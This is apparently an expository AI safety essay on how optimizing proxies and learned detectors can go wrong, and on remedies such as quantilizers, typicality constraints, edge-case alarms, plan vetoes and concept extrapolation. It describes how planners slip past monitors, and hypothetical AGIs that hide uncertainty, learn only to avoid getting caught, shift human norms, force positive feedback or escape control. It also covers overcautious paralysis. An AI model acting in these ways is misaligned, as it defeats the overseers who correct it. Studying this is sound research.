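Moving an extreme can be enough to make it harmless. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 model of when proxies do damage, which shows this. In the model, a state of the world is a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. True value depends on all of them, but the proxy score rises with only some. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and limited resources prevent the planner from raising everything at once.

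In this model, maximizing the score drives every omitted feature to its lowest value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the planner could lower it slightly without affecting the score and spend the freed resources on a feature the score includes. That would raise the score, so the score could not have been at its maximum.

In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither can fall below zero. True value is x + y, but the planner maximizes x alone, so it ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0. True value falls from 6 to 4.25 if both started at 3, but rises slightly, from 4, if both started at 2. The best possible state has both at 3.32, for a total of 6.64.

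Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called Compactness to explain when harm occurs. Roughly, it requires that the feasible states above any given level of true value form a closed and bounded set, even if features could fall without limit. Neth objects that Compactness guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough. The condition also excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can clearly do harm there too.

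He offers two conditions instead. Under Minimal Balance, every best state has some omitted feature above its minimum, so maximizing the score never reaches a best state. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state that minimizes that feature is worse than today's, so maximizing the score eventually leaves the world worse than it was. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts, but Actual Balance holds only if it starts at 3 and 3.

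Actual Balance seems likely to hold for human flourishing. People have many things that they would badly miss but that nobody would think to label in a video.

An accurate typicality constraint would set a higher floor. For example, it might require the planner to keep beauty at or above the lowest level in the reference set.

| Lowest beauty allowed | Happiness the planner reaches | True value |
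|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 2.5 | 3.84 | 6.34 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |

The proof also applies to the new floor, so beauty always ends at the lowest level allowed. The extreme has moved, consistent with the relocation argument. But with a floor above 2, the outcome is better than the starting point of 3 and 3, so a constraint doesn't necessarily fail just because the extreme moves.

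Setting a floor under beauty requires measuring it, and designers who could measure it well would probably have included it in the score. Setting a floor is still easier than adding beauty to the score, because it doesn't require knowing how much happiness a unit of beauty is worth. A typicality measure might even set floors under features nobody has thought of, provided the AI's world model represents them.

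Neth's results describe where optimization ends but not how soon the harm begins. One of his suggestions is to optimize until true value starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. He acknowledges that people may not notice the fall in time, because its effects can be delayed and other events can hide them. The method also requires the AI to let people switch it off.

### Planners that don't take a maximum

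Quantilizers don't satisfy the first premise, because they sample plans instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Their bound on harm is the best reply to the relocation argument when the reference is very safe, because it holds whatever errors the detector makes. But randomness alone isn't enough, because a KL-limited policy also spreads its choices over many plans and can still concentrate on a rare disaster or exploit a flawed imitation of people.

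A planner could also settle for any plan that scores above some bar. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* argues that mild optimization weakens the bias behind the optimizer's curse but doesn't eliminate it. The post itself claims that even an agent that accepts the least impressive option above neutral will be disappointed more often than pleasantly surprised.

Settling for a plan that meets a bar, instead of taking the maximum, helps most when the bar is within the range that good, familiar plans ordinarily reach. In the forty-plan example, the thirty familiar plans are each worth 10, and the ten unfamiliar ones are worthless but have very noisy scores. If the planner picks at random among plans that score at least 10, it chooses an unfamiliar one a little under one time in ten. With a bar of 12, and leaving out searches in which no plan qualifies, it does so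 about six times in ten, which is nearly as bad as always taking the maximum.

### Permitted sets with tolerable errors

A planner can safely take the maximum if the constraint leaves no badly overrated plans. Suppose that everywhere in the permitted set, the score s is within ε of the true value v. Let x be the plan with the highest score and y the permitted plan with the highest true value. Then

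v(x) ≥ s(x) − ε ≥ s(y) − ε ≥ v(y) − 2ε

If the error is at most ε for every permitted plan, the planner loses at most 2ε compared with the best permitted plan, however hard it searches. Testing a random sample can show that errors are small on average, but that isn't enough when the planner can pick out the plans with large errors.

Shrinking the permitted set makes this condition easier to meet, and a small set of common plans may be better than its size suggests. In *Don't over-optimize things*, a character named Bob plans how Alice should travel to another city. He starts with a taxi or the train, and ends up proposing to use the street as a runway and have her parachute onto the hotel roof with an instructor. The essay points out that common options come to mind first, and that they are often common because they are good. Limiting the choice to familiar plans therefore preserves some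 knowledge that the score leaves out. This argument is much stronger for travel than for arranging a flourishing future, which people have little experience with.

Pessimistic scores need a weaker condition. They may be far too low, as long as they are never too high. If y₀ is a familiar plan whose score the designers trust, then

v(x) ≥ s(x) ≥ s(y₀)

The chosen plan's true value is at least as high as the familiar plan's score. Underestimates can make the planner miss good plans, but they can't make it choose a disastrous one. Pessimism can therefore protect against errors that nobody has identified, provided it lowers the score enough wherever they might occur. This condition fails if the search finds a plan that every member of an ensemble overrates in the same way.

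### Ten thousand small errors

A detector's errors can add up across many features, even when each error is so small that the permitted set looks safe. Suppose a plan has 10,001 features that are independent and standard normal among the reference plans. True value depends on only one of them. The detector has learned a weight of 1 for that feature and 0.1 for each of the 10,000 irrelevant ones.

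The planner now shifts the average of its plans by a total distance of 3.2 in the direction that raises the score most, which moves each feature in proportion to its weight. The weight vector has length √(1² + 10,000 × 0.1²), or about 10.05, so the real feature moves by 3.2/10.05, or about 0.32, and each irrelevant feature moves by a tenth of that.

| Quantity | Average change | Ordinary standard deviation |
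|---|---|---|
| Real feature, and so true value | +0.32 | 1 |
| Each irrelevant feature | +0.032 | 1 |
| Detector's score | +32 | 10 |
| Squared length of the plan | +10 | 141 |

The score rises a hundred times as much as true value. The KL divergence is 3.2²/2, or about 5.1 nats, and a KL penalty with β of about 3.1 would select this policy. No single feature looks unusual. A typical-set test that flags 5% of ordinary plans for having an unusual squared length also flags about 5% of the shifted ones.

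So far the shift has raised true value a little. But suppose each irrelevant feature also lowers true value by 0.01 per unit. The total loss is then 10,000 × 0.032 × 0.01, or 3.2, against a gain of 0.32, so the planner would have done better not to shift its plans.

This is only an illustration, and designers could easily catch this version of the problem. With the cost included, the detector's score has a correlation of −0.63 with true value among ordinary plans, so a few dozen accurately labelled plans would show that higher scores tend to go with lower true value. When everything is linear and normally distributed, as here, a shift towards higher scores lowers average true value only if this correlation is negative.

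The problem is harder to catch when the harm begins only past a threshold. Suppose irrelevant features cause no steady loss of true value, but a plan loses 10 points if they add up to more than 300. Among reference plans this total has a standard deviation of 100, so only about one in 740 crosses the threshold. A designer who labels 500 reference plans has about an even chance of seeing none that do. After the shift, the total averages 318 and 57% of plans cross the threshold. Yet the detector's score still has a slightly positive correlation with true value among reference plans.

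A better detector would reduce the danger. If the irrelevant weights were small enough that the score had a correlation of 0.9 with the real feature, a shift of the same length would raise that feature by 2.9, and about 5% of plans would cross the threshold. That risk might be acceptable for a loss of 10 points but not for a catastrophe. A quantilizer with f = 0.01 would also do better than the shifted policy, even with the original detector, because its plans would have at most a 13.5% chance of crossing the threshold.

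Designers could also check the total of the irrelevant features, if they knew to pick that total out of countless others. An alarm on the score itself would be easier to build, because the shifted plans score 3.2 standard deviations above average, but excellent plans would set it off too. Finally, real features are rarely independent. If a few underlying causes determine all 10,000 features, the planner can't move them all slightly in one direction without visibly changing those causes.

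### Ordinary steps in an unusual combination

A similar problem arises when a plan combines a few familiar choices that are never all made together. Suppose a planner is choosing policies for a town. Half of all towns run no buses in the evening, half open their clinic only in the evening, and half ban cars from the centre, where the clinic is. Each pair of policies occurs in a quarter of towns, and the remaining quarter have none. No town has all three, because patients would have no way to get to the clinic.

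Each policy slightly raises the detector's score, perhaps because evenings without buses are quieter, evening appointments suit people with jobs, and streets without cars have cleaner air. The planner therefore adopts all three. Half of towns already have each policy and a quarter have each pair, so checking the policies singly or in pairs finds nothing unusual. Only a check on all three together shows that no town has combined them.

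Designers soon have too many combinations to check each one separately. A plan with 20 yes-or-no choices has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four, and the harmful combination might involve more than four choices.

Measuring the typicality of the whole plan works better. A quantilizer that sampled whole plans from those towns really adopt would never choose all three policies. But a learned measure has to distinguish combinations that people avoid from combinations that nobody has happened to try. Twenty yes-or-no choices allow about a million plans, and a reference set of 10,000 examples includes at most 1% of them. A measure that rejects every plan outside the reference set will reject many harmless ones, while a measure that generalizes may accept the plan that leaves a town with no way to reach its clinic.

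### Whether the search finds the errors

A permitted set may contain overrated plans that the planner never considers. If one permitted plan in a million is badly overrated, a planner that examines a thousand at random has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding one, while a planner that examines ten million is almost certain to. A search that moves step by step towards higher scores may find one after examining far fewer plans. *Goodhart's Curse* explains that a planner can find such mistakes without looking for them.

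The difference between a novelty warning and a novelty penalty matters here too. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) discusses a similar difference among helper models, which train or check a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if it is trained on the helper's output, has situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of its own circumstances), or has more computing power to develop an exploit. It is less likely to do so if its goal is largely independent of the helper's output.

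Keeping a warning out of the objective helps less if the planner predicts that triggering the warning would stop its plan.

### Alex Turner's objection to grader optimization

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks the trouble begins with having an AI maximize any evaluation of its plans. He calls this grader optimization. An agent is optimizing a grader when the grader's output is the main or only thing it wants, but not when it uses evaluations to pursue something else. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not optimizing a grader. He would be if he aimed to find the plan that sounded most fun, whether or not it was actually fun.

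Turner illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She can make him want to do whatever she would evaluate as hard work, or make him want to work hard. Both versions of the child behave alike at first. Then the one who cares about evaluations notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to time spent near the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time by the gym. As he gets smarter, he looks for stranger behaviour that would get an enormous rating from his model of her. The child who values hard work has no reason to look for such behaviour.

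This argument also applies to typicality constraints. Turner argues that if any plan that sets off an alarm gets the lowest possible score, the alarm becomes part of the grader, and the designers still have to get the combined score right for every possible plan. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He makes an exception for a short list of approved plans, because it leaves nothing to exploit.

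His alternative is to give the AI the intended values directly. His follow-up, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, argues that values don't have to withstand a hostile search if they direct the search themselves. An agent that values learning uses that value to decide which plans to consider next. If it can reflect on its own thinking, it will avoid thoughts that might trick it into approving a useless plan, because being tricked would lead to less learning.

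Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepts the warning about graders but not the conclusion that designers should abandon them. He argues that any capable AI's plans must be strongly selected for something. The danger with a grader is a plan that tricks it, while the danger with an instilled value is that it differs from the intended one. The mother who wants her child to value working hard and doing well might instead get a child who values difficult challenges, takes harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Considering only two or three plans doesn't remove the danger, since some process must have selected them from all the others.

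Shah also discusses limiting an AI to plans very similar to ones that people or AIs have already tried. He thinks this would meaningfully improve safety in the medium term. Eventually, though, people will want very novel plans, and the original problem will return.

Byrnes thinks Turner is really objecting to simple graders that nobody updates, that can't consider whether a plan seems sketchy, and that face an extremely large search space. He also argues that direct values have much the same problem. Suppose a programmer gives an AGI a desire for diamonds, but the AGI's concept of a diamond differs from the programmer's. The AGI may then make something that looks to the programmer like an exploited edge case and to the AGI like a clever way of making diamonds. The conflict is still there, but now it is between the AGI and the programmer, so it is easy to miss when looking only at the AGI.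 After they talked further, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing and clarified his definition.

Gillen at first objected that any useful agent must internally do something equivalent to optimizing against a grader, and that Turner had offered no concrete alternative. He withdrew the objection after Turner pointed him to later essays. Turner also doubted quantilizers because nobody had said what the reference distribution and the fraction should be. Gillen answers that his soft optimization sets the fraction, and that its reference is an imitation of people or another set of policies whose outcomes people can evaluate. He agrees that sampling all possible plans with equal probability would require an extremely accurate picture of the goal.

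Another objection, from the AI alignment writer Wei Dai, is that an AI that doesn't maximize would lose to an equally well-equipped one that does. Turner replied that maximizing over all plans wastes effort, because the AI must also defend its own evaluations against everything its search turns up. Wei Dai also pointed out that people invent crazy ideologies while sincerely trying to answer hard questions, so an agent can fool itself without wanting to.

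Turner is probably right that an agent will come across fewer of a detector's errors if it isn't trying to raise the detector's score, which weakens the premise that the search finds them. But his proposal doesn't help when the agent's values leave something out. In Neth's example, an agent that sincerely valued happiness and cared nothing for beauty would end with beauty at zero, just like one that maximized a happiness score. A typicality constraint could still help such an agent by keeping beauty above a floor.

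### Where each approach answers the argument

| Approach | Premise it removes or weakens | What it then depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative concept | Some permitted plans are badly overrated | The concept treats every harmful difference as a large one |
| Novelty penalty | Some permitted plans are badly overrated | No reachable scoring error is larger than the penalty |
| Novelty threshold | Some permitted plans are badly overrated | The search can't reach a dangerous plan that the measure rates as familiar |
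| Typical-set test | Some permitted plans are badly overrated | Every dangerous plan changes the statistics that the test measures |
| Pessimistic score | Some permitted plans are badly overrated | The score is not too high for the plan that the search selects |
| Pessimistic imitator with a KL limit | Some permitted plans are badly overrated, where imitation errors let them in | One of the imitator's models describes the trusted person correctly, and that person almost never risks disaster |
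| KL penalty or limit | The planner takes a maximum | The reference is accurate, scores have no heavy tails, and the detector doesn't greatly overrate rare disasters |
| Quantilizer over whole plans | The planner takes a maximum | The reference almost never causes serious harm |
| Settling for a good enough score | The planner takes a maximum | Good, familiar plans can ordinarily reach the required score |
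| Novelty warning outside the objective | The search finds the overrated plans | Designers limit retries, and the planner doesn't learn to avoid the warning |
| Direct values instead of a grader | The search finds the overrated plans | The instilled values leave out nothing important |

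## Refusing unusual plans inside a brain-like AGI

Byrnes would build caution into the part of a brain-like AGI that makes some thoughts more appealing than others. The AGI could have many thought assessors instead of a single detector for human flourishing. Some would score a plan's safety, including whether it is helpful, deceives nobody and leaves the AGI's own code and motivations alone. Others would score progress on a task, such as designing a better solar panel. He also imagines 30,000 more, one for each word in the dictionary, solely to help programmers follow what the AGI is thinking about.

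The programmers would have to combine the safety and task scores into one valence. Byrnes thinks adding them up is probably a bad idea, because a plan could score terribly on almost every safety assessor and make up for it with an extremely high score on the last one. He would prefer diminishing returns, or a minimum for each score. But an assessor can still give a high score to a plan unlike anything in its training. Byrnes would therefore add a simple algorithm that monitors the AGI's thoughts and raises an alarm at an edge case, where the AGI's learned concepts and preferences are breaking down.

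### Four signs of an edge case

Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a monitor could recognize edge cases, and he suggests four signs to look for. One is high uncertainty in an assessor that predicts a range of scores for each plan instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that the assessor can't tell how good the plan is. This sign might catch a plan to comfort a patient with a half-truth, which people would label inconsistently. It would miss a plan that the assessor confidently misjudges, such as making molecular smiley faces when every smile in the training videos had a high label. It would also raise false alarms over plans that depend on a coin toss, even if the AGI understands them perfectly.

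The computer scientist Benjamin Plaut reports some encouraging evidence about this sign in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. His group gave 15 language models multiple-choice questions from five datasets. In models tuned for chat, the probability of the chosen answer was a poor estimate of how often it was right, but answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be right. This link was stronger in more capable models. A monitor could therefore use a system's uncertainty to rank plans even if the system's probabilities are inaccurate. But nobody had searched for questions that would produce confident mistakes, whereas a planner in effect searches for plans that do.

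Another sign is that the assessors' scores diverge in new ways. A plan to make everyone smile by giving them heroin might score very high for happiness and very low for helpfulness. The monitor would miss plans that the assessors all overrate, and reward models in an ensemble sometimes make such shared errors. Suppose two assessors' scores each have a standard deviation of 1 over ordinary thoughts, with a correlation of 0.9. If a plan scores 3 above average on one and average on the other, the gap between its scores is 6.7 times the standard deviation of that gap over ordinary thoughts. A plan that scores 6 above average on both shows no gap, and a planner that maximizes a combination of the scores will prefer it to the first plan.

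Byrnes would also watch the reward prediction error, the difference between how good something turns out to be and how good the AGI expected it to be. If this error flips between positive and negative as the AGI attends to different aspects of a plan, the AGI may be in a state like feeling torn. A plan to test a promising drug on people without telling them might have this effect. But the error won't flip if no assessor responds to the plan's flaw, such as the loss of beauty in Neth's example. The AGI might also learn not to think about the part that spoils an attractive plan, because it drops thoughts with low valence. Byrnes describes people doing something similar when they shut out another person's suffering.

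The remaining sign is that the AGI's world model settles into a state with a very low prior probability, which suggests confusion. A plan that involves taking stars apart would probably produce this sign, but a plan made of familiar steps or one that leads to a simple bad future might not. For example, an endless game of *The Sims* could be easier to predict than a real society, and so have a higher prior probability than most good futures. The sign would also fade with practice, because situations the AGI often encounters become more probable in its world model.

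Plaut's group tested detectors somewhat like these in CoinRun, a simple platform game. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right wall, still skilfully avoiding gaps and enemies. They then let the agent ask for help, and when it did, a mentor took over for the rest of the level.

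Disagreement among an ensemble and SVDD, a method that draws a tight boundary around familiar inputs, were no better as triggers for asking for help than asking at random when a level began. The two best methods were simpler. One asked when the agent's most likely action had a low probability, and the other asked with a fixed probability at every step. The fixed probability works because an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin, and running to the wall does no harm in this game. It wouldn't help if reaching the wrong goal were itself disastrous.

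Plaut suspects that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than these methods usually have to detect. The game-playing agent had no thought assessors, so the comparison with Byrnes's signs is rough. The experiment still shows that a system can competently pursue the wrong goal in a new situation while standard novelty detectors give almost no useful warning.

### Vetoing the plan

The simplest response to an alarm is to force the plan's valence negative, so that the AGI treats it as a bad plan and thinks of something else. Byrnes calls this conservatism. The obvious drawback is that the AGI may find every plan too uncertain or risky and do nothing. He doesn't consider this dangerous unless the AGI is in charge of, say, a burning aeroplane. He seems to find occasional paralysis acceptable in a first generation of AGIs, which could still invent technology and help to design safer successors.

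Constant paralysis is a bigger problem because programmers would turn the conservatism down until the AGI started doing useful things. Byrnes thinks it is unclear whether the remaining caution would be enough.

Whether refusing unusual plans works depends on how well the alarm separates useful plans from dangerous ones. Suppose the monitor gives each plan an alarm reading, and the AGI rejects any plan above a cutoff. Readings for useful inventions average 4, with a standard deviation of 1. The AGI also considers a thousand dangerous plans that it would otherwise find attractive, and their readings average 7. If all the readings are independent and normally distributed, the number of dangerous plans that pass the cutoff depends heavily on how much their readings vary.

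| | Dangerous readings have a standard deviation of 1 | Dangerous readings have a standard deviation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at which there is a 1% chance that any dangerous plan passes | 2.7 | −1.5 |
| Share of useful inventions that pass at that cutoff | 10% | about 1 in 60 million |
| Lowest reading among the dangerous plans, on average | 3.8 | 0.5 |

If the AGI has thought of ten useful inventions, the lowest of their readings averages about 2.5. Suppose the programmers gradually raise the cutoff until the AGI acts. The first plan they let through will very probably be a useful invention if the spread is smaller, but probably a dangerous plan if it is larger. The average readings are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the programmers would have to know how often dangerous plans look ordinary, including ones nobody has thought of.

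A useful and safe setting is more plausible if the alarm is stricter about the AGI's own actions than about the designs it produces. An invention is by definition unusual, but the work of inventing it can be quite ordinary. To design a solar panel, an AGI could read papers, run simulations and write up the result, as human engineers do. Such an alarm would exclude many drastic plans, but it could still allow a design with a hidden danger that people then build.

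Surprise alone can't show whether the design is good. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues that there is no principled distinction between a clever solution nobody would have thought of and a loophole in the specification. Assessors for honesty and harm could still tell some of them apart, because many loopholes involve something people would clearly object to.

How cautious the programmers can be also depends on what they need the AGI to do. Byrnes has recently argued that once someone builds a brain-like AGI, others will soon be able to build an uncontrolled superintelligence. An AGI that safely cured cancer wouldn't prevent this. If he is right, a setting that allows only modest inventions isn't useful enough, and the programmers will be under pressure to relax it.

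Experiments with language models are more encouraging about the trade-off. Plaut's group tested 12 models as agents on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a benchmark with simulated software tools. One prompt told the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences for any of its possible next actions, or if it needed more information to act safely. An agent that followed this literally would hardly ever act, but the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. A prompt that merely allowed the agent to quit raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01.

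The agents evidently applied the instruction with some common sense. Plaut acknowledges that the benefit might come from prompting the agents to think about safety rather than from quitting, because his group didn't test a safety prompt without the option to quit. A language model also assigned the scores. The tasks didn't require inventing anything, so the results are weak evidence about an AGI whose most valuable plans are also its most unusual.

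### What an ethical human would plausibly do

One of Byrnes's proposed safety assessors would favour plans that follow human norms or, more generally, consist of things an ethical human would plausibly do. This works somewhat like a list of permitted kinds of actions, so it should also exclude tricks that nobody thought to ban.

Byrnes anticipates the joke that an ethical human would plausibly turn the world into paperclips while under alien mind control. He answers that the assessor would match plans to labelled examples instead of interpreting its description literally. This deals with the joke, but matching has its own edge cases, so he wants to combine the assessor with a way of detecting unfamiliar situations. He doesn't quite know how to build either one, and he has no airtight argument that both together would be enough.

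The examples also provide little information about an agent with an AGI's abilities. No ethical human has been able to run a thousand copies of themselves or redesign their own mind. An assessor trained on human behaviour therefore has to extrapolate in the situations where the AGI could do the most damage.

Training the assessor on videos raises what Byrnes calls the first-person problem. In a video, the labels might show that Alice is deceiving Bob. The AGI needs to learn not to deceive people itself, but it might instead learn to dislike deception by anyone. Byrnes thinks people should shut such an AGI off before it escapes their control and kills everyone. A preference for typical behaviour, meant to restrain the AGI's own plans, could go wrong in the same way. The AGI might want everyone to behave typically, and it could prevent people from ever changing.

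Programmers could avoid the problem by letting the AGI act and labelling its actions, but those actions might be dangerous. They also couldn't easily label dishonesty they hadn't noticed, so the AGI might learn only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes suggests that conservatism could help by making the AGI both honest and keen not to get caught. He still considers the approach fraught.

If the programmers can instil first-person preferences, he thinks the AGI should treat harm that is its own fault as much worse than harm it had nothing to do with. It would then tend to do nothing when in doubt, which is a form of conservatism.

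### Standards that drift as the AGI learns

In Byrnes's simplest plan, the AGI's world model keeps changing after the programmers freeze the assessors, so the patterns an assessor responds to can come to represent something else. A frozen assessor for flourishing might eventually respond to something random, and Byrnes imagines the AGI wiping out humans and filling the galaxy with paperclips as a result.

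Freezing the standard of typicality wouldn't stop it from drifting in the same way. The AGI will also form concepts that didn't exist when the programmers set the standard. If these always look unfamiliar, the alarm will go off more and more often. If they resemble old concepts, the alarm may miss plans that are completely new.

Updating the standard using the AGI's own past behaviour creates a different problem. For example, suppose the AGI can act up to 2 standard deviations from the current average, and each round of learning moves that average a tenth of the way towards what the AGI has just done. If the standard deviation stays the same and the AGI always goes to the limit in one direction, the average moves by 0.2 standard deviations per round. After 50 rounds, the AGI can act 12 standard deviations from the original average without ever breaking the rule.

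Using only human behaviour as the standard would slow this down, but an AGI can influence human behaviour too. Byrnes considers an AGI that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible and also wants to follow social norms. It might gradually shift the norms until they allowed what it wanted. He thinks this drift is possible but not inevitable, because an AGI that really cared about the norms could foresee the pattern and object to it. His argument doesn't apply to an alarm that only compares each plan with the current standard, because such an alarm doesn't predict how the standard will change.

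In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argued that continuing to train the AGI's motivations tends to make them fit the reward function too well, so that the AGI exploits the function's errors and edge cases. If the reward includes human feedback, for instance, the AGI might force people to give positive feedback. Vetoing plans carries the same risk, because each veto can teach the AGI to prefer plans that don't set off the alarm.

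Stopping these updates prevents that kind of learning but leaves the assessors out of date. Byrnes has since written that both choices feel unacceptable to him, and that the dilemma is a fact of life for human societies too.

*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* expresses doubt that programmers could manage the drift by regularly pausing the AGI to check what its concepts now refer to, because the world model could have millions of entries that keep changing. A firm that kept pausing to check might also lose to a more careless competitor.

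### Asking a person

Byrnes would much prefer an AGI that can gather information to reduce its uncertainty and stay cautious about whatever remains uncertain. In his simplest sketch, the alarm shuts the AGI down and prints the activity of its neural network. The programmers then work out what it was thinking about and assign a value to the plan by hand. He considers this unrealistic because they probably won't have good enough tools to interpret billions of numbers, whereas with an image classifier they could look at the puzzling picture.

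An AGI that wanted to ask for clarification could use its full intelligence to explain the problem and learn when its questions were useful. But this depends on the AGI having the right motivations, and the conservative veto was supposed to give some protection if it had the wrong ones. "Ask when unsure" is also a learned concept with edge cases. For example, the supervisor might be drunk, confused or dead, or the AGI might ask a leading question.

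Christiano has argued that an AGI that wants to be helpful would correct such flaws in its own preferences. Byrnes isn't convinced that it would correct mistakes about what people want or about how it should communicate with them. He is uncertain but leans towards pessimism.

Plaut also accepts that a misaligned agent would hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends his approach to be part of training an agent to be aligned, not a way to catch a misaligned one. The agent should be uncertain about its true objective so that it has a reason to ask for help.

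His group has proved that asking a mentor can work under strong assumptions. Trial and error cannot guarantee a good result if one action leads to a reward of 1 forever, another leads to 0 forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance, but a mentor can show the agent which action to take. The agent must also be able to apply what it learns to similar situations, though less reliably as they become less similar.

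Given this and some standard assumptions from learning theory, there is an algorithm whose number of requests and total reward lost compared with the mentor both grow more slowly than time. The agent therefore asks less and less often, and its average loss per step approaches zero. This also limits permanent disasters, because an early one would reduce reward at every later step. But the algorithm has to measure the similarity of situations perfectly, and the CoinRun detectors fell far short of that. Like the pessimistic imitator that asks for help, the method shows what caution could achieve if the agent knew much better what is unfamiliar.

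A second theorem covers agents without a mentor. At each step, the agent either follows its learned policy or takes a safe fallback action worth 0. The learned policy earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation, and its reward can't change by more than L for each unit of distance from there. If r(0) is the reward in the most familiar situation, the reward at distance d is at least

r(0) − Ld

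With r(0) = 1 and L = 2, the policy can't do harm within distance 0.5, and the worst possible reward at distance 3 is −5. The agent can therefore explore nearby situations at limited risk, learn where its policy works, and keep using the fallback in very unfamiliar ones. It explores a larger area when it has more time to benefit from what it learns.

This is a better way to end paralysis than lowering the setting until the agent acts, because the size of the possible loss determines how far the agent may go. But the proof assumes that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, whereas a planner chooses which situations to enter. It also assumes that harm increases gradually with distance, a condition that a trace of toxin in a burrito can break.

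### Extending the concept to new cases

Refusing and asking both treat the AGI's concept as unusable outside familiar cases. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wants the AGI to extend the concept instead. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, he calls it "model splintering" when the features behind a goal stop occurring together, and "concept extrapolation" when the goal is extended to cases where this happens.

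Armstrong gives the example of an AI that learns from photographs of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". While the expression and the word always match, the AI has no need to distinguish them. Once it can change the text, it could put "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling. Armstrong wants the AI to notice that the two no longer match and generate several interpretations of its reward, one based on faces and another on text.

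There could be an enormous number of candidate features, because every curve of a smile might count as a separate one. Armstrong's experience with images suggests that unlabelled data can narrow them down. If faces and captions vary separately in new pictures but the two halves of a smile don't, the face and the caption are the useful features to consider. This helps when new data show that features can vary separately, but it may not help when a planner creates the first example of them doing so.

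The AGI then has to act on several candidate interpretations. Armstrong suggests combining them conservatively, with diminishing returns, such as by adding the logarithms of their values. Suppose two interpretations of flourishing have values x and y, and the AGI can divide 10 units of resources between them. If each unit for the first raises x by 2 and each unit for the second raises y by 1, maximizing x + y puts everything into the first. Maximizing ln x + ln y gives each 5 units. Unlike a veto, this lets the AGI choose a new kind of plan as long as the plan does reasonably well on both interpretations.

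Armstrong calls the combination a placeholder. It can work when candidates merely compete for resources, as even flourishing and paperclips do, but it fails when one candidate values exactly what another opposes. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that a new feature of the world could always allow such opposites. For instance, someone might want a high bank balance until some date and a low one afterwards. Armstrong would ignore such a reversal without evidence for it. That seems reasonable, but it relies on the AGI sharing human judgements about which changes are relevant.

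Armstrong doesn't claim that concept extrapolation must succeed, and he thinks experiments will reveal more than theory about when it does. He is encouraged that people in the past extended "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Byrnes sees no obvious source of truth for harder cases, such as what flourishing would mean for hybrids of people and computers or for superintelligent octopuses. Armstrong says that human rights would similarly be harder to define if Neanderthals were still alive. He suggests that people could widen the definition or choose not to create such edge cases. An AGI that avoided creating edge cases might forbid society to change, as in Byrnes's original example.
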